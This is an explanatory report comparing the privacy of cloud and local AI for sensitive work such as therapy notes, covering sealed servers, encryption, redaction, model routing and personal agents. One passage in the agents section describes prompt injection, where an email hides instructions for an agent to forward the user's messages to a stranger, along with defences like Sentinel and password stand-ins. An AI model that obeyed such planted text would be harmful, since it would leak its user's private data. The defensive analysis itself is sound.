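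The hospital's server, like a cloud provider's, holds thousands of patients' data in one place, so a break-in could expose all of it. Keeping the records in the building protects them from a provider's mistakes but not from the hospital's own, and the hospital has to install security updates that a cloud company would install for its customers.

### One large target or many small ones

The therapist's laptop can be stolen or infected whether the therapist uses local or cloud AI. With a cloud chatbot, a thief who gets past the lock screen will probably find the browser still signed in and be able to read every past conversation. Using the cloud therefore adds the provider's risks to most of the risks the laptop already has.

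| What happens | With an ordinary chatbot account | With a model on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks into the provider's storage | Chats of many customers at once, possibly including the therapist's | Nothing |
| A court orders the provider to keep its logs | The therapist's chats stay in storage, even after deletion | Nothing |
| Police search the laptop | Files on the laptop, and any account that is signed in | Files on the laptop, including saved chats |
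| Malware infects the laptop | Files, and often the chatbot account | Files, including saved chats |
| The user leaves a model server open | Doesn't apply | The model, and any data connected to it |

Large providers employ security teams, watch for intruders day and night and fix known weaknesses quickly, while many people put off updates for months. But millions of conversations are worth far more effort to an attacker than one therapist's laptop.

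Suppose a million people use AI for private matters. If they all use one provider that has a 1% chance each year of leaking everyone's data, an average of 10,000 people have their data exposed each year. The average is the same if they all use their own machines and 1% of those are broken into each year. The real percentages are unknown and could be very different from each other. But the cloud loss would probably come as one large breach after many years without any, while the local losses would come every year and mostly go unreported. Cloud users would also face some of the local losses, because malware on their own machines can reach their accounts.

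The averages also leave out who can prevent the loss. The therapist can encrypt the disk, install updates, turn off cloud features and delete old summaries, and a person who does all this is probably safer with a local model than with an ordinary chatbot account. Someone whose laptop hasn't been updated in two years gains less protection from running the AI on it, and a clinic that can't maintain a server may protect its patients better with a zero-retention cloud contract.

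## Designs that keep data private while using the cloud

A clinic with a zero-retention contract still has to trust the provider, because the provider's servers process each note in readable form. Engineers have worked on four ways to reduce the need for that trust. A provider can run the model inside hardware that its own staff can't look into, or compute on text that stays encrypted throughout. A user can remove personal details before sending the text, or do part of the work on a local machine and send the rest to the cloud.

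### How a sealed server handles a note

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 article introducing the company's sealed service, describes how text can leak while an ordinary cloud server is processing it. Extra logging during a repair may accidentally record thousands of requests, and an administrator who backs up a server during an outage may copy users' data.

On most servers, confidential computing protects a virtual machine, whose memory the processor keeps encrypted so the rest of the server can't read it. On Apple's own servers, the protected area is the whole machine, and administrators have no way to log in.

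To check an attestation, the therapist's laptop needs a record of the expected software. For each release, Apple computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. Apple adds the fingerprint to a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected, and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

When the therapist asks for a summary, the laptop receives a list of available servers and an attestation for each. The attestation, certified by the server's security chip, links the server's encryption key to the fingerprint of the software it is running. The laptop rejects any server whose software fingerprint isn't in the log, then encrypts the note so that only the remaining servers can open it. The machines that route requests within the data centre never hold the key needed to decrypt it.

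The note travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the laptop's internet address but can't read the note, and Apple's servers never see the address. A single-use credential shows that the request comes from a device entitled to the service without revealing whose it is. Someone who broke into one server would therefore get a random sample of requests and couldn't steer a particular therapist's notes to it.

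Inside the server, the software decrypts the note, runs the model, encrypts the summary for the laptop and deletes the data. The server has no general-purpose log, so only a fixed set of statistics about its operation can leave it. It also generates a new encryption key for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The therapist still has to trust the company that made the chip, because the attestation depends on the hardware. Apple also writes the laptop software that checks the attestation. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a server may handle notes for weeks before outsiders can examine its software. The log can't stop Apple from shipping a bad release, but it makes one hard to hide. The design gives much better protection than an ordinary chatbot against a dishonest administrator or a thief with a stolen password.

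### Apple, Google and Meta

Meta (2025) announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025. It lets WhatsApp users summarise unread messages or get writing suggestions without showing their messages to Meta. Google followed in November with Private AI Compute, which its Pixel phones use for tasks such as summarising recordings. Apple extended its own system to Google's data centres in June 2026.

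| | Apple's own servers | Apple in Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | Nvidia AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip | Google AI chips and AMD processors | Nvidia AI chips and AMD processors |
| What checks the server's software | The user's device, against Apple's public log | The user's device, which accepts only software that Apple has approved | Google's internal systems | The WhatsApp app, against a log that Cloudflare runs |
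| What outsiders can inspect | The software and parts of its source code | The software, with access to live test servers | Fingerprints of the software, and a summary of an outside audit | The software and parts of its source code |

How the servers' software is checked matters most. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a phone will connect only to servers that can use a particular secret key, and Google itself checks a server's software before letting it use the key. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for NCC Group, a security firm Google had hired. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, traces the chain of checks back to Borg Prime, the program that manages jobs across Google's network. If Google made Borg Prime approve an altered server, that server could copy users' data elsewhere.

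Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has protected users well against rogue employees, and that users' data is at risk only if Google decides to expose it "as a whole organization". They call this risk unavoidable because Google also makes the chips. That holds for the chips, but Apple and Meta also use logs that outsiders can read, and a phone won't send data to an altered server unless that server appears in the log. In November 2025 Google published only fingerprints, and had not yet carried out its plan to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

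Meta goes further than Apple in one respect by having another company keep its log. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) also describes an in-app report that shows users how their requests were handled. But Meta now lets the sealed models search the web, which requires sending search queries outside the protected area.

### What outside inspectors found

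Publishing software is useful only if people examine it, and people who have done so have found real faults. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Meta has since fixed them.

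The firm's first lesson is never to trust data that the fingerprint doesn't cover. The fingerprint describes the program, but the program may also read a settings file when it starts. If the fingerprint leaves out that file, whoever runs the server can edit it to change the program's behaviour and still pass the check.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Macs and an iPhone without Apple's help. They confirmed that the devices follow the published protocol and that answers don't depend on a user's earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers keep no user data.

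They also found that the running service differed from the documents. Apple's "one-time" credentials worked two to five times. The servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code, and didn't check that the two credentials in a request belonged together. A server that holds both credentials could link requests from the same device, but not identify its owner.

None of this exposes a note, but the missing signature check is worrying because anyone who read only the source code would have thought the check was running. Researchers also can't compile Apple's source code into the exact program it ships, so they have to examine the finished program, which is much slower.

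Accountants examine how Apple prepares its servers for use, a step users cannot check from their devices. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers this preparation for the year to April 2026 and comes with a report from Ernst & Young.

### What runs where on an Apple device

Apple described its current set of five models, built in collaboration with Google, in June 2026.

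| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion weights | On the device | Everyday text and images |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion weights | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices and dictation, among other things |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own servers | General requests too heavy for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On Apple's own servers | Making and editing pictures |
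| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is too big to keep in the memory of most phones. Apple keeps it in the phone's much larger flash storage, and for each request the software loads only the 1 to 4 billion weights likely to be needed. At 4 bits each, these would take up 2 GB or less. The software changes the selection only occasionally while generating text, because flash storage is too slow to supply different weights for every token.

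Dittmar and colleagues tested which features run on the device in macOS 15.4 (2025). Proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarising a text, listing its key points or turning it into a table sent the text to Apple's servers. macOS didn't notify the user when this happened and had no setting to keep everything local. A therapist who selected a session note and clicked "Summarize" would have sent it to a sealed data centre.

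The paper's results also show that the Mail app's automatic previews ran on the device, and that only summaries and replies the user asked for went to Apple's servers. This contradicts the paper's warning that the servers receive all of a user's emails once the AI features are on.

Apple is more open about Google's servers. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iOS 26 and iOS 27 ask for permission before sending data there. Apple's protections in Google Cloud also go beyond ordinary confidential computing. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps its own tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent makers, so an attacker who compromised only Intel, for example, couldn't fake it. Apple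 was still phasing in all the protections in summer 2026.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google holds only encrypted requests and can't replace the software, because Apple's devices refuse any software that Apple hasn't approved. To read the requests, a government would have to make Apple approve an altered release, which would appear in a public record, or make Google attack its own hardware.

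### What it takes to break a sealed server

The cryptography in this arrangement proves which software the hardware reports running, but the hardware can fail. Meta acknowledges that researchers have "repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass" this kind of protection. InfoQ therefore overstates the guarantee when it describes the arrangement as cryptographic proof that no operator can see the data.

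Some published attacks need physical access to the server, so that the attacker can attach equipment that reads or alters data passing between the processor and its memory. Most others need control of the software around the protected area, plus either a hardware flaw or a side channel. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it touches, that can reveal what the protected program is doing.

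In its white paper, Meta acknowledges weaknesses in the hardware it uses. AMD doesn't count some side-channel attacks as flaws in its protection, so Meta has to deal with them in its own software. The Nvidia chips Meta uses don't encrypt their own memory or the links between chips, though newer Nvidia chips can encrypt the links. For protection, Meta relies partly on the memory being in the same package as the chip, and on nobody selling equipment fast enough to intercept data on the links.

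Few attackers could meet these requirements besides the operator's own staff, intruders already deep in its systems, and governments that can enter the building. If the relay hid users' addresses properly, even these attackers would mostly get requests from people they weren't targeting. An investigator who wanted one patient's notes would find it far easier to seize the therapist's laptop.

### Computing on text that stays encrypted

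Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware. The user sends encrypted text, and the server computes on it without the key and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. The user has to trust only the mathematics and their own device.

Multi-party computation gets a similar result by splitting the data among several companies. Suppose a laptop has to multiply the private number 7 by a model weight of 3. It picks a random number, 52, and sends it to one company, then sends 7 − 52 = −45 to another. Neither company can work out the 7 from its number alone. Each company multiplies its number by 3, giving 156 and −135, and the laptop adds the results to get 21. The user has to trust that the companies won't share their numbers with each other.

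Adding and multiplying by a known weight are the easy steps. A language model also multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by one another, an enormous number of times for every token, and in multi-party computation the companies have to exchange messages for each of these multiplications. Homomorphic encryption needs no such messages, but each operation on encrypted numbers takes vastly more computation than the same operation on ordinary ones.

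Anderson and colleagues say that the best homomorphic encryption methods are "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI. They estimate that a modern AI request takes millions to billions of times more arithmetic than the small jobs these methods can handle, such as producing a digital signature.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used multi-party computation to run a model with 7 billion weights, and took about five minutes to produce one token. At that rate, the therapist's 500-token summary would take almost two days. The A100 chip that Zhang and colleagues timed needed about 57 milliseconds per token with a model of about that size, which is roughly 5,000 times faster, though the hardware was very different. Even if methods have since become a hundred times faster, the summary would still take 25 minutes with a model this small.

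### Removing personal details first

A filter can replace the names, addresses, dates and similar details in a note before the note goes to an ordinary cloud model, so the provider sees "Patient A" instead of "Maria Lopez". The cloud model summarises the altered note, and the software puts the real names back into the summary.

The filter has to run on the user's device, or the application maker still receives the full note. The list that matches "Patient A" to Maria Lopez has to stay there too, since anyone with both the list and the altered note can restore the names. A small local model can do the filtering, and the therapist can read the result before sending it. The therapist still has to trust the filter to be thorough, and the provider with any identifying details it misses.

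Filters that remove private details before a request goes to the cloud miss some of them. *PAPILLON* (2024) tested a set-up in which a local model rewrites the user's request, a cloud model answers the rewritten version, and the local model uses that answer to write its own. The best version still leaked 7.5% of the private details, and its answers stayed good for 85.5% of requests. If each detail independently has a 7.5% chance of leaking, a note containing ten of them has about a 54% chance of leaking at least one. A leaked surname would defeat the purpose of the rewriting, though a leaked street name may be harmless.

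Filtering out private details lowers the quality of answers because some of those details matter. A model can't judge whether a dose is safe without the patient's age, or spot a seasonal pattern in a patient's depression without the dates. A good filter replaces details with vaguer ones where it can, such as "in her seventies" for 74 or "three weeks later" for a date, but only someone who understands the question knows which details the answer needs.

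Even a perfect filter for names leaves details of the patient's life that can identify them to people who know them. Language models can also infer personal traits from such details. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments, and the best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Running the comments through an anonymisation tool first gave little protection, because the models could still use what people talked about and how they wrote.

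Redaction protects a therapy note less well than most text, because the note consists largely of one person's circumstances. It suits documents where identity is incidental, such as a contract being reviewed only for its wording.

### Dividing the work between two models

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated how much routing could save over a day, compared with sending every question to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They used 80.2 million questions of the kinds they had used to test local models. Each question went either to one of four small models on M4 Max computers or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip that answered 16 questions at a time.

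| How often the router chooses correctly | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

The savings are almost exactly proportional to the router's accuracy because the simulation sends every misrouted question to the large model, which costs more but still gives a good answer. A real router will also send some hard questions to a small model, and the user will get a poor answer and may not notice. The figures for imperfect routers therefore overstate quality, unless something checks the small model's answers.

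Most of the saving comes from using smaller models rather than from running them on the user's own computer. The small models could handle 80.7% of the questions, leaving 19.3% for the large one. If those harder questions cost about as much as the average, the large model accounts for 19.3 of the 26.2 percentage points of cost that remain with a perfect router. The small models on the M4 Max computers account for the other 7 or so. Free cloud hosting for the small models would raise the saving only from 73.8% to 80.7%, and hosting at realistic prices would leave it near that range. A company that only wants to cut its bill can route between two hosted models, so the reason to put the small one on the user's device is privacy.

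Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) divide individual tasks between a local and a cloud model, rather than assigning whole requests to one or the other. In *Minions*, the local model reads the user's long documents and the cloud model, which never receives them in full, directs the work. Suppose the therapist wants to know which medicines a patient has tried and why each one was stopped, and the patient's file is 300 pages long. The cloud model might instruct the local one to go through the file page by page and list every medicine and why it was stopped. The local model sends back its findings, and the cloud model combines them into an answer or starts another pass.

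In the first version, the two models chatted with each other. This cut the cloud bill by a factor of 30 but reached only 87% of the cloud model's performance, because the small model struggled with long documents and instructions with several steps. The version that gave the small model short passages and simple instructions reached 97.9% and cut the bill by a factor of 5.7. The tests used financial, medical and scientific documents, so the result is relevant to the therapist's file.

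*Minions* is a method for saving money, and it protects privacy only partly. The provider never sees the full 300-page file, but it sees the question and the extracts, and a list of one patient's psychiatric medicines is about as sensitive as anything in the file. The extracts are short enough for the therapist to check and redact, which would be impractical with the whole file.

Engineers can also split a model's weights among the device, a nearby server and the cloud, as in the systems Chen and colleagues describe. The device can run the first layers and send the resulting numbers instead of the text. People can't read these numbers, but software can often reconstruct much of the text from them, because they must carry most of its meaning for the remaining layers to answer. This method is better suited to running models too big for one machine than to protecting privacy.

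### The request that routing doesn't solve

Most routers choose a model based on how difficult the query is, but a user who cares about privacy also needs a router that accounts for how sensitive the data is. These criteria can conflict, as when a difficult query contains sensitive data.

| | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Translate a menu. Any small model will do, wherever it is cheapest. | Summarise a session note. A local model does it well, and the note stays on the laptop. |
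| **Hard** | Compare the published trials of two antidepressants. A frontier model in the cloud is best. | Work out from ten years of notes why a patient got worse. A local model may get it wrong, and an ordinary cloud service would receive the whole history. |

A router for sensitive data has to run on the user's device, for the same reason that a filter does. Its mistakes are also more serious, because a private question sent to the cloud can't be taken back, while an easy one sent there by mistake wastes only a few cents. If the therapist's router recognised 95% of session notes as sensitive, it would still send out about 8 of the 160 that the therapist summarises each month. A fixed rule that nothing in the patients' folder leaves the laptop is cruder but safer.

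A router has no good place to send the patient's ten-year history if the only choices are a weak local model and a strong cloud model that exposes the data. A sealed server is the most promising third choice, but few people can yet use one to ask a frontier model any question they like. Apple, Google and Meta mostly use sealed servers for particular features in their own products, although PPC Land reports that Meta has added a private chat with its assistant. Closed models are available on sealed servers only if their developers or hosting partners offer them that way.

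A clinic with some technical help could build its own sealed system. InfoQ reports that Google has released open-source tools that keep prompts encrypted until they reach a sealed server, and has begun renting out sealed machines with cheaper Nvidia chips. The clinic could run a large open-weight model, some months behind the frontier, on such a machine, and the cloud company couldn't read the notes without attacking its own hardware. A hospital with its own servers could run the same model on them without sealing.

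A therapist working alone can often ask a general medical question instead. Asking why a patient got worse requires sharing the patient's history. But if the therapist already suspects that the trouble began when the patient stopped a particular drug, they can ask any frontier model whether stopping that drug suddenly can cause those symptoms, without mentioning a patient.

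## Where AI agents and their memory run

A therapist who wants more than summaries might use a personal agent, which works for one person over weeks or months. A chatbot receives only the notes the therapist pastes in, whereas an agent has standing access to the therapist's email, calendar and files and keeps what it learns.

### The program, the memory and the model

A personal agent consists of a program, a memory and a model, and each can be on a different machine. The program sends the model the information for a task, and the model uses it to propose the next step. The program carries out that step and sends the result back to the model. The memory holds what the program has saved about the person, often as ordinary text files.

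Suppose the therapist types "Move Maria Lopez to next week". The program looks up Lopez in its memory and finds that she can only come after work. It sends this to the model, which proposes checking the calendar. The program sends the free slots to the model, gets back a draft email and, once the therapist approves, sends it. If the program and memory are on the laptop but the model is in the cloud, the model's provider has received a patient's name, her availability and part of the therapist's calendar.

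Users usually install OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular open-source agents, on their own computer or server and message them through an ordinary chat app. The agent's memory stays on that machine, but by default both agents send nearly every request to a frontier model in the cloud, according to *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026). These requests can include parts of the memory, so over a year the provider could receive most of it, though it may have to delete each part within 30 days.

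| Agent | Where the program runs | Where the memory is | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, as most people use them | The user's computer or server | The same machine | A provider's cloud |
| OpenJarvis | The user's computer | The same machine | The same machine |
| nanoMuse | The user's phone and computers | The same devices, with the text of synced chats on a shared server | A provider the user chooses, or the user's own machine |
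| Meta's Muse | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | The same virtual machine | Meta's cloud |
| OpenAI's dots | A cloud computer that OpenAI supplies | OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's cloud |

### The agents of September 2026

Four companies launched personal agents within three weeks in September 2026, and all four agents run in the cloud. Meta (2026) announced Muse on 8 September. Each user's copy runs on "its own dedicated computer in the cloud", which also stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services. People use Muse through its app or WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app.

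OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer, runs on GPT-6 Astra and can work around the clock, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. Users can reach a dot from ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams, and connect it to more than 4,000 apps.

The other two were Today, from a new company of the same name, and Manus Cue, which gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet. *nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) lists both as running on cloud computers. Liu and colleagues develop a competing agent, so they have an interest in how rivals look, but their description of Muse and dots matches what Meta and OpenAI have published.

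In all four products, the user's phone and laptop mainly provide access to the agent, much as thin clients did for programs on company servers in the 1990s. Companies decide separately where to run their agents and whether to publish their models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, a month before launching Muse. A technically skilled user could in principle run Muse Glimmer at home with another developer's agent program.

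These agents are spreading quickly. Muse launched only in the United States, with a free version that Meta says covers most of what people need. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

### Why the program runs in the cloud

An agent that watches for a cancelled appointment overnight needs a machine that stays on. Most people don't have one, and a laptop can't do much with its lid closed. They can still do this without using a vendor's agent, by leaving a small desktop running or by renting a server for a few dollars a month and installing OpenClaw on it.

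A cloud agent is also easier to use from several devices, because they all connect to one copy of the memory and one conversation. If the agent runs separately on a phone and a laptop, the two copies need a way to sync, and they can't do so while either device is off.

The security argument is stronger. An agent reads text from strangers, such as web pages and incoming email, and that text may contain instructions meant to trick the model, an attack called prompt injection. If an email to the therapist contains hidden instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, the model may propose doing so. An agent with full access to a laptop could then send out anything on the disk.

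Muse's program runs in a separate virtual machine and can reach only what the user has connected to it. A second program, Sentinel, checks everything the agent tries to send out and asks the user for permission when necessary. Liu and colleagues describe a further protection for tasks that need a password. The agent gets only a stand-in, and the real password replaces it outside the agent's reach, after approval. Because the agent never has the real password, it can't reveal it even if the model is tricked.

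An expert could set up a similar separation at home, but few people would. The separation protects less as the user connects more accounts. The therapist's email is as sensitive as most of the laptop's files, and Muse needs access to it to be useful.

An agent program can use a better model in the cloud without running there itself. OpenClaw, for example, can already use a frontier model while running on the user's own computer. Liu and colleagues point out that cloud computers can use only services with a web page or a programming interface, and many banking and government phone apps have neither.

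### A lasting record

Muse connects to people's email, calendar, finances, health and fitness data and smart-home devices, SiliconANGLE reports. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include spotting an increase in an internet bill, noticing that a recently bought television has become cheaper, and looking for apartments within the user's budget. These tasks require information about what the user spends, what they own and where they might live next.

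Much of the personal data an agent uses is already in some company's cloud. The therapist's calendar may be with Google and the bank records with the bank. An agent brings them together and adds its own notes. The objection to the National Data Center, proposed in the 1960s, was also that it would bring separate records together.

Liu and colleagues read what appears to be a copy of Meta's instructions for Muse. According to the copy, the agent keeps a file on who the user is, a searchable bank of memories, and a map of the people and groups in the user's life, with a file for each. Background jobs update the map. They can't verify where the copy came from, and Meta may have changed the instructions since October. If the copy is accurate, a therapist who used Muse for appointments could end up with a file in Meta's cloud on every patient, without the patients' consent.

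Meta's safeguards for Muse are mostly settings and promises. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things, see a log of what it has done and opt out of having their conversations used for training. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the data in the virtual machine with its advertising systems, but users have to take this on trust. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* contrasts this promise with the fact that Meta built the world's largest behavioural advertising business.

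In September Meta also announced Muse Confidential VM, due later in 2026. It will encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that the ordinary version doesn't stop Meta from reading the data.

A sealed agent is harder to build than a sealed summary service because it has to keep years of memory and work on it while the user is asleep, whereas a summary server can delete a note within seconds. The user's key, or one derived from it, would presumably have to stay available inside the protected area all night, so the protection would depend on the hardware for much longer. If Muse sends extracts from the memory to ordinary servers that run the model, those servers can read them.

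OpenAI is acquiring Ona, whose technology lets customers run long agent tasks on cloud infrastructure they control. A business could then keep the agent program and its files in its own cloud account, while OpenAI would still run the model.

### Replacing the cloud model with a local one

An agent's memory stays entirely hidden from a provider only if the model also runs locally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, from Stanford University and Lambda Labs, tried this in May 2026 by replacing the cloud model in existing agents with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights and fits on an ordinary laptop. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, PinchBench and GAIA. PinchBench has 23 everyday jobs, such as managing a calendar, handling email and doing research. GAIA has questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

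| Set-up | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 in the cloud | 96.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen3.5-9B | 88.4% | 41.5% |

Hermes Agent lost 25 points on PinchBench and 33 on GAIA after the same swap. Part of the loss comes from the smaller model and part from the program around it. The developers of these agents wrote the instructions, tool descriptions and memory settings for a large cloud model. When software rewrote only the instructions, the score rose by about 5 points.

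OpenJarvis, the team's own system, makes all of these parts adjustable. The table's last row shows results for the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, with only the software around it changed. This recovered 77% of the loss on PinchBench and 57% on GAIA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the original drop to design rather than ability, which seems right for the office tasks. They acknowledge that GAIA's reasoning is beyond a model of this size, whatever the settings.

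They then used cloud models to improve the set-up further. A frontier model reads records of the local agent's work and groups its failures, for example questions the agent got wrong because it never opened the calendar. It then proposes changes, such as a clearer description of the calendar tool, a different limit on the number of steps, or extra training of the local model. The software tries each change on test tasks and keeps it only if the targeted failures decrease and no other group of tasks gets worse by more than one percentage point. The search stops when scores no longer improve, and the finished agent runs without the cloud model.

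### How close the local agents came

In the paper's abstract, Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that this search brought local agents within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average. In their detailed results, however, the 3.2-point gap is between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-122B before any search. The search raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B, a model about one-fourteenth the size of Qwen3.5-122B, from 67.4% to 82.3% over eight benchmarks, which is 1.2 points below Opus 4.6.

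The result is likely to be weaker in ordinary use. The team ran a separate search for each benchmark with three different cloud models and reported the best of the three. The 82.3% is therefore the average score of eight specialised agents, while the therapist would have one agent for everything. The team also ran the search only for local models, so the comparison is between a tuned local agent and an untuned cloud one.

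The average also gives a test with 15 tasks the same weight as one with 100. The local models beat Opus 4.6 on the smaller test, which measures whether a model calls tools correctly. Without that test, the gap grows from 1.2 to 2.7 points for the tuned Qwen3.5-9B and from 3.2 to 4.6 points for Qwen3.5-122B. PinchBench adds little to the comparison because several cloud and local models score 100% on it. On GAIA, probably the hardest test of general assistance in the set, the tuned Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 62%.

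The tuning clearly helps, and a small local agent that has been tuned can probably do routine office work well. I don't expect a model on the therapist's laptop to match a frontier model on unfamiliar jobs, particularly as Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

### What the 800-fold saving leaves out

Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the average cost of a query at 0.9 cents with Opus 4.6 and about a thousandth of a cent with a local model, hence their 800-fold saving. The local figure covers only fees to outside companies, such as those for web searches.

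In the paper's own measurements, Qwen3.5-122B used 10,834 joules on a request with 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, running on a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, which cost $3,499 in April 2026. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.045 cents of electricity. Including it reduces the saving from 800-fold to about 20-fold. An average query is probably shorter and uses less electricity.

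The machine costs far more than the electricity. Spread over 36 months, it comes to $97 a month. At 100 queries a day, a rate the paper uses elsewhere, that adds 3.2 cents to each query, so the local agent costs almost four times as much as Opus 4.6. The two break even at about 380 queries a day, which an agent that works all day might reach.

The paper also reports that local agents finished about four times faster than cloud ones, but that advantage depends heavily on the machine. By the same measurements, a $999 Mac Mini running Qwen3.5-9B would take nearly nine minutes to process that long request, while the Mac Studio, running the much larger model, would take about a minute and a half. Nine minutes is fine for an overnight job but too slow for rescheduling a patient who is on the phone.

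### Keeping personal data out of the redesign

The finished OpenJarvis agent doesn't need a cloud model, but during the search a cloud model reads records of the agent's work. These could include the therapist's emails and patients' names. Saad-Falcon and colleagues limit this in three ways:

- Before any record leaves the computer, a scanner removes personal details, passwords and anything else the user has told it to look for, such as medical record numbers.
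- Users choose which kinds of record the cloud model may read. By default, the software holds back records from data sources marked as sensitive, and users can exclude particular conversations.
- Users who want nothing to leave the machine can have a larger local model run the search instead.

These are sensible precautions, but filters of this kind miss some details, and the paper doesn't test how many this one misses. The main results also come from benchmark tasks, so they don't show how well the search works on a real person's records after the scanner has removed the details. A cloud model might not be able to tell why the agent confused two patients if it can't see their names. The team didn't use a local model to run the search in its main experiments either.

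The therapist could avoid most of the problem by running the search on invented patients and appointments, which the paper allows. A single search costs about $16 in cloud fees. The agent could then work with real patients' records without a cloud model, although its web searches and email would still leave the laptop.

### nanoMuse

Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China built nanoMuse as an open-source counterpart to Muse and first released it on 25 September 2026. It runs a complete agent on each phone or computer instead of one agent in a data centre. On Android phones and computers, the agent can operate other apps through the screen, including a banking app that a cloud agent can't reach. It can't do this on iPhones because Apple doesn't let one app operate another.

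The devices exchange messages through a relay, a small server that anyone can run. Liu and colleagues estimate that renting one costs $4 to $6 a month outside mainland China. The relay stores the text of the conversations a user chooses to sync, but not their files or images. A user with a single device doesn't need a relay.

Users can also choose a model from one of eighteen providers or connect the agent to a model on their own machine. With a provider's model, nanoMuse has the same weakness as OpenClaw, because the provider receives whatever the program sends at each step. The therapist would get full privacy only with a local model, but would then face the loss of quality that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured.

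The project's shared relay also has a setting that keeps the text of chats with the project's own hosted models to train an open model. It is on by default for new accounts. Liu and colleagues say this is the choice they are least sure of. A therapist who moved from a commercial chatbot to nanoMuse for privacy would have to find and switch off much the same setting as before.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a security gap between nanoMuse and Meta's system. nanoMuse has its own version of Sentinel, which checks each action and never reuses an earlier approval for a payment. But this checker runs on the same device as the agent, so someone who takes over the device also takes over the agent. nanoMuse also doesn't keep the real passwords out of the agent's reach, as Meta's system does. Liu and colleagues have no figures yet for how often the agent succeeds when it operates a screen, so its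 performance can't be compared with Muse's.

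## How people and organisations choose

A therapist who moves work from a cloud model to one running on a laptop gets more privacy but usually worse answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on the task, and a short calculation can express its net value in dollars.

### A threshold for local AI

The cloud's advantage on a task is the value of a right answer times the gap in accuracy, minus the extra price of using it. Its disadvantage is the extra chance that data reaches the wrong party, times the harm that would follow. Local AI is better when the disadvantage is larger, which is when:

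*harm from exposure > (value of a right answer × accuracy gap − the cloud's extra price) ÷ extra chance of exposure*

Suppose a correct summary of a session note is worth $2 to a therapist. A cloud model gets 95% of summaries right and a model on the therapist's laptop gets 80% right, so the cloud model's extra accuracy is worth 30 cents per note. The cloud model also costs 3 cents more per note, which reduces its advantage to 27 cents, and sending the note there adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure. At that risk, the expected harm equals the 27-cent advantage if an exposure would do $270 of harm. The laptop is the better choice if exposure would do more harm than that; otherwise the cloud is.

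Most patients would put the harm far above $270 if the note reached an employer or a former spouse. But the formula uses the average harm over all exposures, and in many of them nobody would read this particular note.

These figures are illustrative, and some matter much more than others. The table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $270 |
| The cloud costs nothing extra | $300 |
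| The cloud costs 6 cents extra | $240 |
| The local model gets 90% right | $70 |
| The local model gets 94% right | None, because local is better whatever the harm |
| A right answer is worth $20 | $2,970 |
| The extra chance of exposure is 1 in 100,000 | $27,000 |
| The extra chance of exposure is 1 in 20 | $5.40 |

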